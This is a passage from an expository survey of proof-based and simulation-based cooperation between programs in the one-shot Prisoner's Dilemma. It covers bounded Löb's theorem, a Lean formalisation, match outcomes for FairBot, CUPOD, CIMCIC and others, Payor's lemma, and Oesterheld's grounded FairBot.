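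Nonstandard numbers do matter in steps 3, 4 and 7, where PA itself has to prove that one length is smaller than another for every large k. A theorem of PA must hold for nonstandard numbers as well as ordinary ones. Critch's condition on f requires only that the inequality be true of ordinary numbers, and some computable functions satisfy such inequalities even though PA cannot prove that they do. This is no obstacle for bounded FairBot if E is a polynomial, because f(k) is then k, and PA can easily prove that k outgrows any power of log k. Levine appears to have this need for provability in mind when he asks for a proof, for a specific proof system, of the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires.

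Critch's later versions do not address the objection. An August 2016 version of the preprint, from a month after Stevens's note, puts k̂ in the same place and does not mention nonstandard proofs. The journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019), does not cite Stevens.

Two years after the journal version, Barasz and colleagues added a note to their paper's online listing, saying that bounded analogues of its results had yet to be proved. Taken literally, the note conflicts with Critch's result about FairBot. It makes more sense if they were withdrawing their 2014 assurance that *all* their theorems would carry over. In the preprint, Critch only predicts that the other programs in their paper will have bounded counterparts. PrudentBot is harder because it relies on a stronger system to establish that certain searches fail, and a bigger budget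 may not make up for the lack of that system.

### A proof checked by computer

The weakest part of Critch's argument was the estimate that the work of checking a PA proof within PA grows linearly with the proof's length. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) replaced this estimate with a proved bound. They wrote their proof in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs whose core program, the kernel, checks every step.

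Duclaux and colleagues chose a particular proof system, whereas Critch had described the features one should have. Their system is PA with two extra constants, one for each action, and an axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, counting a formula again each time it is carried over to another step. So only finitely many proofs fit within any length limit, and no proof is shorter than the sentence it proves. The system compares with the assumptions of Critch's theorem as follows.

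| Assumption | In Duclaux and colleagues' system |
|---|---|
| The system can express every computable function | True, because it extends PA |
| It writes k in about log k symbols | True, because it uses binary numerals |
| It allows abbreviations | Not needed |
| Checking a proof inside the system has a linear cost | Replaced by a proved polynomial bound of degree 16 |

With a bound of degree 16, doubling the length of a proof could multiply the work of checking it by about 65,000. That bound is still good enough for the theorem, because the argument only requires checking proofs whose length is at most a power of log k. But the high degree can raise the threshold that the argument guarantees. If the work were exactly (log₂ k)¹⁶, it would stay below k only once k exceeded about 3.5 × 10³². The actual work may be far less, since the theorem gives only an upper bound.

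From this bound they derive a version of Critch's theorem, which they use to prove that bounded FairBot, which they call DupocBot (for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), cooperates with itself for every sufficiently large k. The development also covers many other programs and has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. About 96,000 of the lines are used to establish the bound on the resources needed for checking. Before completing that part, Duclaux and colleagues had a proof of bounded FairBot's cooperation that assumed the bound without proof.

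The work took about two months, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. The kernel checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it, so the agents' role matters less than it might seem. Readers still have to trust the kernel, an existing library of formal logic, and ten definitions of things such as the length of a proof and what it means to run a program. A mistake in a definition could lead to a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

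The Lean proof also makes Stevens's objection harder to maintain. The proof's threshold is a natural number in Lean, and its budgets limit actual finite derivations. Any doubt about whether Lean's natural numbers are the ordinary ones would also apply to every theorem that holds for "all sufficiently large n".

### How large is the threshold?

Nobody knows how large k has to be. The proof by Duclaux and colleagues relies in places on Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that certain proofs exist without giving their lengths. They therefore show that a threshold exists but don't calculate it. A limit of a few thousand symbols might be enough, or the threshold might exceed the memory of any computer.

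Their definition of length gives a rough minimum for k. Since no proof is shorter than the sentence it proves, k must be at least the length of the sentence "bounded FairBot cooperates with its copy". In the language of arithmetic, that sentence must include a definition of what it means to run a program that searches for proofs, which probably takes thousands of symbols.

Levine's survey lists the size of the threshold as an open problem. Löb's theorem guarantees a proof of P whenever there is a proof of □P → P. Levine first asks how long the shortest proof of P might be if the proof of □P → P is k symbols long. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would, he writes, turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". As a first experiment, he suggests writing out two programs in full, using a proof system weaker than PA, and recording the smallest budget at which they cooperate.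 One could then check whether that budget grows polynomially with the length of the programs.

In principle, one could find the smallest such budget for bounded FairBot by running two copies with k = 1, then k = 2, and so on, since each run must end. But the sentence that the programs try to prove changes with k, so success at one budget does not guarantee success at the next. Establishing the threshold would still require a proof that covers all larger budgets.

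### The cost of searching

Even a known threshold would not make the programs practical. A naive search checks whether each string of up to k symbols is a proof of the right sentence. Suppose the proof system uses 16 symbols and a computer can check a trillion strings per second.

| Budget k | Strings of exactly k symbols | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10¹² | 1 second |
| 20 | 10²⁴ | 38,000 years |
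| 30 | 10³⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |
| 100 | 3 × 10¹²⁰ | 8 × 10¹⁰⁰ years |
| 1,000 | 10¹²⁰⁴ | 4 × 10¹¹⁸⁴ years |

For k = 30, the search would take about three million times the age of the universe, and 30 symbols are not enough even to state what bounded FairBot has to prove. A computer a million times as fast could handle only about five more symbols in the same time. Duclaux and colleagues therefore describe the search as finite but impractical, and prove how their programs behave instead of running them.

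A better search would build proofs from valid steps instead of trying every string. This would eliminate nearly all the candidates, but the number left would probably still grow exponentially with proof length.

Cooperating can take much less time than defecting, though. By Critch's argument, the proof that two FairBots cooperate has a fixed length plus a multiple of log k. A program that tries shorter strings first will therefore find the proof long before using up a very large budget. Against a DefectBot no proof exists, so the program must examine every string within the budget before it can defect. Raising the budget far beyond the threshold adds relatively little to the time two FairBots need to cooperate, but an enormous amount to the time either needs to defect.

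Alice could also save Bob's program most of the work by sending it a proof as a hint, separately from her source code. Checking a proof is easy compared with finding one, so the hint would let Bob's program reach the same decision sooner. But if his program gave up whenever no valid hint arrived, the existence of a short proof would no longer guarantee that it cooperates, and Critch's argument as it stands would not apply.

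## Which proof-limited programs cooperate with which?

Bounded FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself once its budget is large enough, but Alice and Bob may submit different programs. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) worked out several such matches in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* and listed others they could not settle. Below, both programs have the same budget k, which is large unless stated otherwise, and "FairBot" means bounded FairBot.

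### A generous default

CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") is FairBot with the two actions exchanged. It searches for a proof of length at most k that its opponent defects against it. If it finds one, it defects, and otherwise it cooperates.

CUPOD seems more cooperative than FairBot. It defects only after proving that its opponent will defect too, so it never exploits an opponent, but unlike FairBot, it can be exploited. If its proofs are limited to 10 characters, it cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

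Two CUPODs defect against each other because of Löb's theorem, just as they do when their searches are unlimited. Without the theorem, one would expect them to cooperate by default, because a proof that they defect seems to need the same endless regress as a proof that two FairBots cooperate.

Let D(k) be the statement that CUPOD with budget k defects against a copy of itself. If D(k) has a proof of length at most k, both copies find it and defect, so D(k) is true. Peano Arithmetic (PA) can prove this implication for every k from the source code. The bounded Löb theorem then implies that both copies defect for every k above some threshold.

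An agent takes its default action only when its proof search fails, and between two copies the search succeeds. Two CUPODs do cooperate if their budgets are too small to find the proof, so a bigger budget leaves them worse off. Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen to two institutions that cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. They advise such institutions to adopt a policy more like FairBot's before revealing how they work. This is only an analogy, but it shows that openness can be harmful.

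### Programs that test a conditional

FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. CIMCIC, short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent", needs only a proof of the conditional "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". It is still unexploitable if its proof system proves only truths. Whenever CIMCIC cooperates, it has proved the conditional and made the first half true, so its opponent must cooperate too.

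Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. A short proof that both cooperate would give each of them a proof of its conditional in a few more lines, and both would then cooperate, so Löb's theorem applies again. The same argument works for CIMCIC against FairBot. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) includes CIMCIC and FairBot among the programs that form a program equilibrium with a copy of themselves.

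DIMCID, or "defect if my cooperation implies defection from the opponent", is meant to avoid being exploited. It defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues posed its match with CooperateBot as an easy exercise and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. But Duclaux and colleagues prove that DIMCID defects against every program, including CooperateBot, once k is large enough.

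The reason is that a logical conditional is true whenever its first half is false.

1. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects. Then "DIMCID cooperates" is false, and a few more lines prove "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects".
2. DIMCID finds that proof and defects.
3. So PA proves that if there is a short proof that DIMCID defects, then DIMCID defects. By the bounded Löb theorem, it defects.

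This argument doesn't depend on the opponent's behaviour. DIMCID's conditional was supposed to describe what would happen if DIMCID cooperated, but DIMCID can make it true just by defecting.

CIMCIC's conditional has the same weakness, but it does no harm. A short enough proof that CIMCIC defects would also prove the conditional, which would make CIMCIC cooperate. The proof's conclusion would then be false, so no such proof exists.

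The outcomes for these programs are as follows.

| | FairBot | CUPOD | CIMCIC | DIMCID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | both cooperate | FairBot defects, CUPOD cooperates | both cooperate | both defect |
| **CUPOD** | | both defect | undecided | both defect |
| **CIMCIC** | | | both cooperate | both defect |
| **DIMCID** | | | | both defect |

### Exchanging the two actions

Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates, but could not prove it. The conjecture would follow if the two programs had to take opposite actions, because FairBot is unexploitable and so would have to be the one that defects. The programs are mirror images, but this does not guarantee opposite actions, because exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker. If the checker wrote one action as 0 and the other as 1,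 for example, facts about one might have shorter proofs than facts about the other.

Duclaux and colleagues close this gap by choosing a proof system that treats the two actions alike. It adds to PA the axiom that one action's constant is 0 and the other's is 1, without specifying which is which.

1. Take any proof and exchange the two constants throughout. The axioms of PA do not mention them, the extra axiom is still an axiom after the exchange, and the rules of logic apply as before. The result is a proof of the exchanged sentence, with exactly the same length.
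2. FairBot searches for a proof of "CUPOD cooperates with FairBot". The exchange turns each program into the other, so this sentence becomes "FairBot defects against CUPOD", which is what CUPOD tries to prove.
3. With equal budgets, then, the two searches either both succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, and each would have proved something false. So both fail, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

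Step 2 takes some care because a sentence of arithmetic refers to a program by its code number, and exchanging the constants leaves an ordinary number unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore refer to each program by an expression that contains the constants and yields the mirror-image program's number when they are exchanged.

The result holds at every budget. FairBot gets 3 and CUPOD gets −1, although each was searching for a proof of a true statement. Cooperating by default gains CUPOD nothing against a copy of itself and lets FairBot exploit it.

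Equal budgets are essential. If CUPOD cooperated, a FairBot with a vastly larger budget could go through every string CUPOD examines, prove that CUPOD's search fails, and so prove that CUPOD cooperates. FairBot would then cooperate too.

### The undecided pairs

Duclaux and colleagues tabulate the outcomes for twelve programs, including FairBot, CUPOD and CIMCIC. They determine the outcome for 69 of the 78 possible pairs, counting each program paired with itself, and leave 9 undecided. Each undecided pair includes either FairBot or CIMCIC, and its outcome depends on whether a program can prove, within its own budget, that another search with the same budget fails.

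The simplest case is FairBot against CupodTrollBot, which defects if it finds a proof that its opponent's code is CUPOD's and otherwise cooperates. FairBot's code is different, so CupodTrollBot finds no such proof and cooperates. FairBot will cooperate too if it can prove, in at most k symbols, that CupodTrollBot cooperates. To do this, FairBot has to prove that there is no proof of length k that its code is CUPOD's. Proving that the codes differ is easy but not enough, because an inconsistent system could also prove that they are the same. FairBot therefore has to rule out a contradiction in the proof system, at least among proofs of about length k.

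A proof that a search fails does not always fit within that search's own length limit. Suppose a program searches for a proof, of length at most k, that it defects against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The search must fail, because success would make the proved statement false, so the program defects. Any proof that the search fails can therefore be turned into a proof of about the same length that the program defects. If both proofs fit within k, the search would have found the second one and succeeded, which is a contradiction.

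The logician Pavel Pudlák studied how many symbols the system needs to prove "no proof of length at most n ends in a contradiction". *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) reports that he found proofs of length polynomial in n for a wide class of theories, and that he and Harvey Friedman showed that any proof needs at least n^ε symbols, for some ε greater than 0.

The outcomes of the nine pairs depend on whether a system can prove in about n symbols that it contains no contradiction of about length n, which these bounds leave open. If FairBot could prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates, the system would have a proof of about k symbols that it contains no contradiction of about length k. So if someone showed that such proofs always need noticeably more than n symbols, all nine pairs would be settled in the same way, with FairBot or CIMCIC defecting and its opponent cooperating. Duclaux and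 colleagues report these outcomes by default and repeat their analysis with the alternatives.

Two reasonable ways of counting the symbols in a proof might give different outcomes for the same pair of programs. For a proof system with an additional rule, Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) gives a lower bound of roughly n/(log n)², and an upper bound proportional to n for certain theories with finitely many axioms. PA has infinitely many axioms, so the upper bound does not directly apply. Even if it did, "proportional to n" could mean n/3 or 3n, and a proof of 3n symbols would not fit within a limit of n.

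### A bounded PrudentBot

Whether PrudentBot works with a limit on proof length depends on the same problem. In the version by Duclaux and colleagues, it cooperates if and only if it finds two proofs of length at most k: one that its opponent cooperates with it, and one that its opponent defects against DefectBot.

The PrudentBot of Barasz and colleagues makes the second check in the stronger system PA+1. The bounded version uses the same system for both proofs, so against FairBot it must prove, within its own budget, that FairBot's proof search fails against DefectBot.

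| Opponent | If the failure proofs do not fit | If they fit |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | PrudentBot defects, CooperateBot cooperates | the same |
| DefectBot | both defect | the same |
| CUPOD | PrudentBot defects, CUPOD cooperates | both defect |
| FairBot | both defect | both cooperate |
| CIMCIC | both defect | both cooperate |
| PrudentBot | both defect | both cooperate |

Critch and colleagues asked whether a bounded PrudentBot exists. One does, but it might be no more cooperative than DefectBot. If the proofs it needs do not fit within its limit, it defects against all fourteen programs in its part of the Lean development, including itself.

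Duclaux and colleagues say that with budgets there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget. This is true in their framework, where all programs use one proof system, but bounded programs in general can use different systems. Suppose PrudentBot again used PA+1 for the DefectBot check, with a budget of k. In PA+1, a single proof shows that FairBot defects against DefectBot at every budget. Applying it to a particular k adds only about log k symbols, so the proof fits easily within the budget. PA can verify that it fits, and the bounded Löb theorem should then give mutual cooperation. The same reasoning seems to work for two PrudentBots. The open problem may therefore be less about whether a useful bounded PrudentBot can exist than about what happens when it must make both checks in the same system with the same budget.

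### Equilibria and populations

Knowing who cooperates with whom makes it possible to ask which programs Alice and Bob should submit. Duclaux and colleagues study this for eight programs. Four are CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and CUPOD. The others run their opponent's code against test programs:

- TitForTatBot treats its opponent as the opponent treats CooperateBot.
- DBot does the opposite of what its opponent does to DefectBot.
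- OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects against programs that cooperate with DefectBot. It cooperates with others if they cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent's treatment of it.

The table below shows the payoff to the program in each row. Asterisks mark undecided pairs, whose payoffs are given for the case where the failure proofs do not fit.

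| | Cooperate | Defect | TitForTat | DBot | OBot | EBot | FairBot | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **TitForTatBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **DBot** | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1* | 2 |
| **OBot** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **EBot** | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1* | 2 |
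| **FairBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3* | 0 | 3* | 2 | 3 |
| **CUPOD** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

If players may choose programs at random, the equilibria fall into three groups. Both programs always cooperate in the first group and always defect in the second. The third is a single equilibrium in which each player submits CooperateBot with probability 1/2, OBot with probability 1/3 and EBot with probability 1/6. Both programs then cooperate with probability 11/18, and each player's average payoff is 1.5.

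In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits FairBot with probability at least 1/9. The rest can be CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot, so it would average more than 2 if CooperateBot's share exceeded 2/3. OBot gets 2 from CooperateBot and 3 from TitForTatBot, so when CooperateBot's share is 2/3, TitForTatBot's can be at most 2/9, which leaves at least 1/9 for FairBot. Without FairBot, the other seven programs have no fully cooperative equilibrium.

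Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs meet at random and those that earn more than average become more common. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. FairBot survived in every one, and CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived with it in 955. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, but a weak one, because in a population made up almost entirely of DefectBots, FairBot and DefectBot both get 0 from DefectBot, but FairBot gets 2 from another FairBot.

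The result depends somewhat on which programs are included. Removing CUPOD does not change the share of populations that reach full cooperation. Adding CupodTrollBot and a similar program, DupocTrollBot, reduces that share to 97.5%. DupocTrollBot defects only against FairBot, which it recognises by its exact code, so DefectBot scores 3 against it and FairBot scores 0. Also adding CIMCIC and its mirror image restores the share to 100%, because DupocTrollBot cooperates with CIMCIC. If the failure proofs in the original set of eight do fit, 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation, and the rest are still defecting when the simulation ends.

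These variations are modest, since all the sets contain FairBot and most of the same other programs. One program designed to target FairBot was enough to leave a few populations defecting, and a set with several such programs might lead to much more defection. The simulations also don't penalise programs for searching for proofs. Even a small penalty would favour CooperateBot over FairBot in a fully cooperative population, which would eventually help DefectBot.

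None of the sets includes PrudentBot. Critch and colleagues thought it might drive CooperateBot out of a population, which would make it harder for DefectBot to survive. PrudentBot could do this if it cooperates with FairBot and itself, because it would earn as much as FairBot does against both and get 3 from every CooperateBot. If it cooperates with neither, it gets 0 from both, and it would gain less from CooperateBots as they became rarer.

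## Can programs secure cooperation without Löb's theorem?

Löb's theorem explains every case so far in which two proof-searching programs cooperate. Slightly different programs can cooperate without the theorem, and others cooperate by running each other's code, without using proofs.

### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a result that serves much the same purpose as Löb's theorem but has a simpler proof. Critch presented it in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023).

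**Payor's lemma.** If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Critch's follow-up, *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, describes □x → x as a kind of trustworthiness, in which the group will cooperate if it can prove that it will. The premise is then that the group will cooperate if it can prove that it is trustworthy in this sense. Given the premise, PA proves each of the following.

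1. x → (□x → x). This is a tautology, since a true statement follows from anything.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by the first two rules of provability. (The first is that PA can prove that its theorems are provable, and the second is that it can join proofs of "if φ then χ" and φ.)
3. □(□x → x) → x, which is the premise.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by the first rule.
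6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

The proof of Löb's theorem also needed the third rule, □φ → □□φ, and the sentence ψ, which amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ". The proof of Payor's lemma needs neither. The remaining self-reference is in the programs, whose rules mention the group's own cooperation.

Payor's lemma assumes so little that it holds for many operators besides provability, as Kumar (2023) points out in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*. For example, it holds for knowledge in the partition model. Löb's theorem fails there, because Kx → x holds for every x, so the theorem would make every x true.

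PA can already prove anything the lemma yields, because line 4 is the premise of Löb's theorem, which gives x immediately. The lemma does not apply directly to two FairBots, because their code supplies only □x → x, and deriving Payor's stronger premise from that requires Löb's theorem. The lemma therefore helps only if the programs are designed to satisfy the stronger premise.

### Cooperating groups

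Critch does this for three programs, which can belong to Alice, Bob and Carol. Let E be "all three cooperate", and let □ᴱφ mean that φ has a proof in each of the three programs' proof systems, all of which extend PA. Each program cooperates if it can prove, in its own system, that

□ᴱE → E.

So if all three systems prove this sentence, all three programs cooperate. In symbols, this is □ᴱ(□ᴱE → E) → E, the premise of Payor's lemma with E in place of x. The first two rules hold for □ᴱ because they hold for each system separately. By the lemma, PA proves E.

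Critch counts about six lines of logic for this approach, against about eighteen for one that begins by proving Löb's theorem. A person therefore has less to follow, but the line count is a weaker guide to how long a program would have to search, which depends on the number of symbols in the proof.

A reader of Critch's post worried that a conditional is also true when its first half is false. If Alice's program could prove that E has no proof, it would cooperate without any evidence that the others will. The reply was that PA cannot prove any sentence unprovable in PA, since that would prove PA's own consistency. This is right if everyone uses PA, but the theorem allows different systems. Suppose Alice's program uses PA+1 (PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent), Bob's uses PA, and Carol submits a DefectBot. PA proves that Carol's program defects, so PA+1 can prove that PA never proves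 E. The conditional □ᴱE → E is then provable in PA+1, and Alice's program cooperates with a defector. The simplest remedy is for everyone to use the same system.

Payor's post, *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), gives several variations. In the simplest one for two players, Alice's program cooperates if it proves □A → B, which means "if there is a proof that Alice's program cooperates, then Bob's program cooperates". If Bob's program is FairBot, this sentence is part of its definition, so the proof is immediate. The proof takes a few more steps if Bob's program is a copy of Alice's, which cooperates if it proves □B → A.

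1. PA proves A → (□B → A), a tautology.
2. So it proves □A → □(□B → A), by the first two rules.
3. Bob's program cooperates if □B → A is provable, so PA proves □A → B.
4. This is the sentence that Alice's program was looking for, so it cooperates. By the same argument, so does Bob's.

A program that cooperates *only* when it finds a proof of □A → B is as safe as FairBot. If Alice's program finds one, PA can verify that it has, and so proves A, then □A, then B. Conversely, any proof of B gives a proof of □A → B in one more step. The program therefore cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent will, which is FairBot's rule, but the new wording makes mutual cooperation easier to prove.

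Payor extends this to three players by having each program look for a proof that, if its own cooperation is provable, the other two cooperate. This works because, if Carol's cooperation is provable, Alice's and Bob's programs only need to establish each other's cooperation, which they can do as a pair. The other two therefore cooperate if Carol's cooperation is provable, which is what Carol's program was trying to prove.

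Payor also describes a group that relies on one shared process, X. Each member cooperates if it can prove that X activates, and X activates if it can prove the sentence "if X's activation is provable, everyone cooperates". The members' rules directly imply that sentence, so X activates and everyone cooperates. This version is the easiest to check, but Payor warns that a central process can be manipulated when its checks are unreliable.

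At the end of the post, he notices that his constructions resemble Löb's theorem more than he had hoped, and shows how to prove the theorem with a process like X. He later added that he still thinks the constructions have a better foundation, but can't yet explain why very well.

### Limited budgets and probabilities

All of this assumes that proofs can be any length. A length limit should affect Payor's lemma less than Löb's theorem in one respect, because the lemma does not use the third rule and so does not need a system to check its own proofs efficiently.

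But limits create a new way to be exploited. Suppose Alice's program cooperates if it proves "if some proof of at most k symbols shows that I cooperate, then Bob's program cooperates". If Bob submits a DefectBot, which never cooperates, Alice's program has to prove that no proof of at most k symbols shows that it cooperates. If no such proof exists, PA can prove this by checking every string of at most k symbols. With a large enough budget, her program would find this argument and cooperate with the DefectBot.

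A comment under *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* suggests a design that avoids this. The program tries every length i up to its budget, and cooperates if it finds a proof of length i that

"if a proof of length i + C shows that I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates",

where C is a constant. Once the program has found such a proof, C more symbols are supposed to be enough to prove that it cooperates. The first half of the sentence is then true, so the second half must be true as well. The comment claims that two of these programs cooperate if both budgets are large enough, and that they can also cooperate with bounded FairBot.

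This is a sketch, and a constant C looks too small. Proving that the program cooperates means proving that its search succeeded. This requires checking a proof inside the system, which takes more work the longer the proof is. An allowance that grows with i might work instead. Another reply under the post conjectures a bounded form of the lemma itself, with short, medium and long proofs in the appropriate places, and says the calculations are not yet precise.

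Programs that are confident about each other without being certain could reason with probability instead of proof. But Löb's theorem no longer holds after that change because, as the researcher Abram Demski explains in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), someone can be nearly sure that her opinion about x is accurate while thinking x very unlikely.

Payor's lemma has better prospects. Let □x mean "x has a probability of at least 0.9". The second rule then fails in general, because someone who is 90% sure of φ and 90% sure of "if φ then χ" may be only 80% sure of χ. But line 2 of the proof still holds, because it applies the rule only to a tautology, and x is never more probable than something it logically implies. Lines 5 and 6 need only that theorems have probability 1.

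It is still not known whether probabilities can obey these principles when the sentences are about the probabilities themselves. Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (2023) proves a version from two assumptions but does not check that they are consistent, and calls the result very limited evidence that the lemma carries over in general. Later that year, Kumar claimed in a post that a version holds in an existing theory of self-referential probability. He has since added a note that the post's framing is somewhat confused and should not be taken literally, though he stands by some of its core intuitions. The forum's reference page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes a probabilistic generalisation as only a possibility.

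### Running the opponent's code

Two programs that simulate each other need something to stop the simulations from nesting forever. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) uses randomness for this. His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

Suppose that ε is 0.05 and that Alice and Bob both submit this program. Alice's program has a 95% chance of simulating Bob's, which has a 95% chance of simulating Alice's, and so on. Each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so the chain lasts 1/0.05 = 20 runs on average, counting the first. It exceeds 100 runs about 0.6% of the time, and the probability that it never ends is zero. The last run in the chain always cooperates, and every earlier run copies the one after it, so both programs cooperate with probability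 1.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round.

If Bob submits a DefectBot instead, he gets 3 when Alice's program cooperates outright and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.15, compared with 2 if he had cooperated. More generally, if his program cooperates with probability q, he averages 0.15 + 1.85q, which is highest when q = 1. Two copies of Alice's program are therefore a program equilibrium. With these payoffs, this remains true for any ε up to 2/3, where a DefectBot also averages 2.

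| ε | Average runs in the chain between two copies | DefectBot's average payoff | Grounded FairBot's average payoff against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.003 | −0.001 |

### What simulation can sustain

Oesterheld's approach supports fewer outcomes than Tennenholtz's programs, which check for exact copies of themselves. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that Oesterheld's simulations may multiply for ever when there are three players. For example, if each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.95, each run starts 1.9 new runs on average.

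Simulating one opponent at random doesn't always help. In one of their examples, Bob and Carol can each either give 3 to all three players or take 8 for themselves, and Alice can fine one of them 3 and give it to the other. If everyone cooperates, each gets 6. If Bob defects, he gets 11, and a fine from Alice only reduces this to 8. He ends up with less than 6 only if Alice fines him and Carol defects too, which leaves him with 5. But if both Bob and Carol are defecting and Alice's program simulates only Bob's, it cannot determine whether Bob defected first or was punishing Carol for defecting in a simulation further down.

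Cooper and colleagues solve this by letting all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many earlier "rounds" each program must look back on. If there are none, the program acts at once. Otherwise it simulates every program, including itself, in each earlier round, giving each simulation the same sequence with some of the first numbers removed. The simulations then have a fixed maximum depth, and Alice's program can identify who defected first. With such programs, players can sustain any combination of average payoffs that the game allows, provided each player gets strictly more than the others could limit them to.

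Without shared random numbers, similar programs still achieve more than Oesterheld's original. They can sustain full cooperation in the example with Alice's fines, where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the three actions. But Cooper and colleagues prove that, for games in general, no programs of this kind can sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's can. Which outcomes they can sustain is still an open question.

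Looking further back takes much more computation. In the version with shared numbers, each extra round triples the number of runs between two players, because the program simulates both programs again in every earlier round. The programs always finish, but for small ε their average running time is infinite by default, because rare long histories take so long to simulate.

### Proof or simulation?

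For two players and a simple opponent, simulation takes far less computation than proof search. Two grounded FairBots need only about twenty runs of a few lines of code each. Against a DefectBot, a single simulation is enough, while bounded FairBot has to exhaust its proof-search budget. But if the opponent's program takes an hour to run, so does each simulation of it.

Critch takes the opposite view in *Acausal normalcy* (2023). He argues that formal proofs are much more efficient than simulations because they can handle nested arguments without an endless chain of simulations. This is plausible for a proof that someone has already found, but it leaves out the search for the proof, which takes nearly all of the computation.

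Proof is safer than simulation. If its proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a defector, while the grounded FairBot does so 5% of the time. The grounded FairBot also copies a simulated move, which may differ from the real one. Against a program that tosses a coin, it cooperates 52.5% of the time, however the real coin lands. And it depends on the opponent's code being unable to detect when it is being simulated. Opponents that never stop running are another danger, and Cooper and colleagues exclude them by restricting the programs players may submit. Bounded FairBot would reach the end of its search and defect against such an opponent.

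Simulation works better than proof search against unfamiliar opponents. The grounded FairBot only has to run its opponent's code, while FairBot needs a proof about that code, which Cooper and colleagues note may be difficult or impossible to find if the opponent is, for example, a large neural network.

People who lack the resources for either method sometimes use cruder checks. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the interviewer Daniel Filan recalls a tournament in which many programs cooperated with any opponent whose code contained a string that meant "I will cooperate with you". A defector could presumably include the string too, and Filan doubts that the check quite makes sense, but he thinks such tricks can be better than nothing.

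### Do the two kinds cooperate with each other?

Alice might submit a program that searches for proofs while Bob submits one that simulates. Oesterheld shows in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that the two programs can still cooperate. Let F be the statement "FairBot cooperates with the grounded FairBot", and let G be "the grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

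1. If G is provable, FairBot cooperates, so □G → F.
2. If FairBot cooperates, the grounded FairBot cooperates too, either outright or by copying. So F → G.
3. Together these give □G → G, and by Löb's theorem PA proves G. Both programs therefore cooperate.

CIMCIC cooperates when it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". It doesn't need Löb's theorem against the grounded FairBot, because that sentence follows directly from the grounded FairBot's definition. Payor's two-player program obeys FairBot's rule, so the argument for FairBot also applies to it.

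PrudentBot cooperates only with opponents that provably defect against DefectBot, but the grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time. Oesterheld therefore changes PrudentBot to require only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 0.95, PrudentBot and the grounded FairBot cooperate. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects, and the grounded FairBot cooperates only the 5% of the time that it does so regardless of its opponent.

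If θ is low enough, any two of FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the grounded FairBot form a cooperative program equilibrium. The program that cooperates only with exact copies isn't compatible with any of them. These results are for unlimited proof searches. In practice the search would have to be bounded, because the grounded FairBot can copy FairBot's move only after running FairBot's code. Bob's program would therefore have to run the proof search that simulation was supposed to avoid in 95% of games.

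## Does cooperation by proof do without common knowledge?

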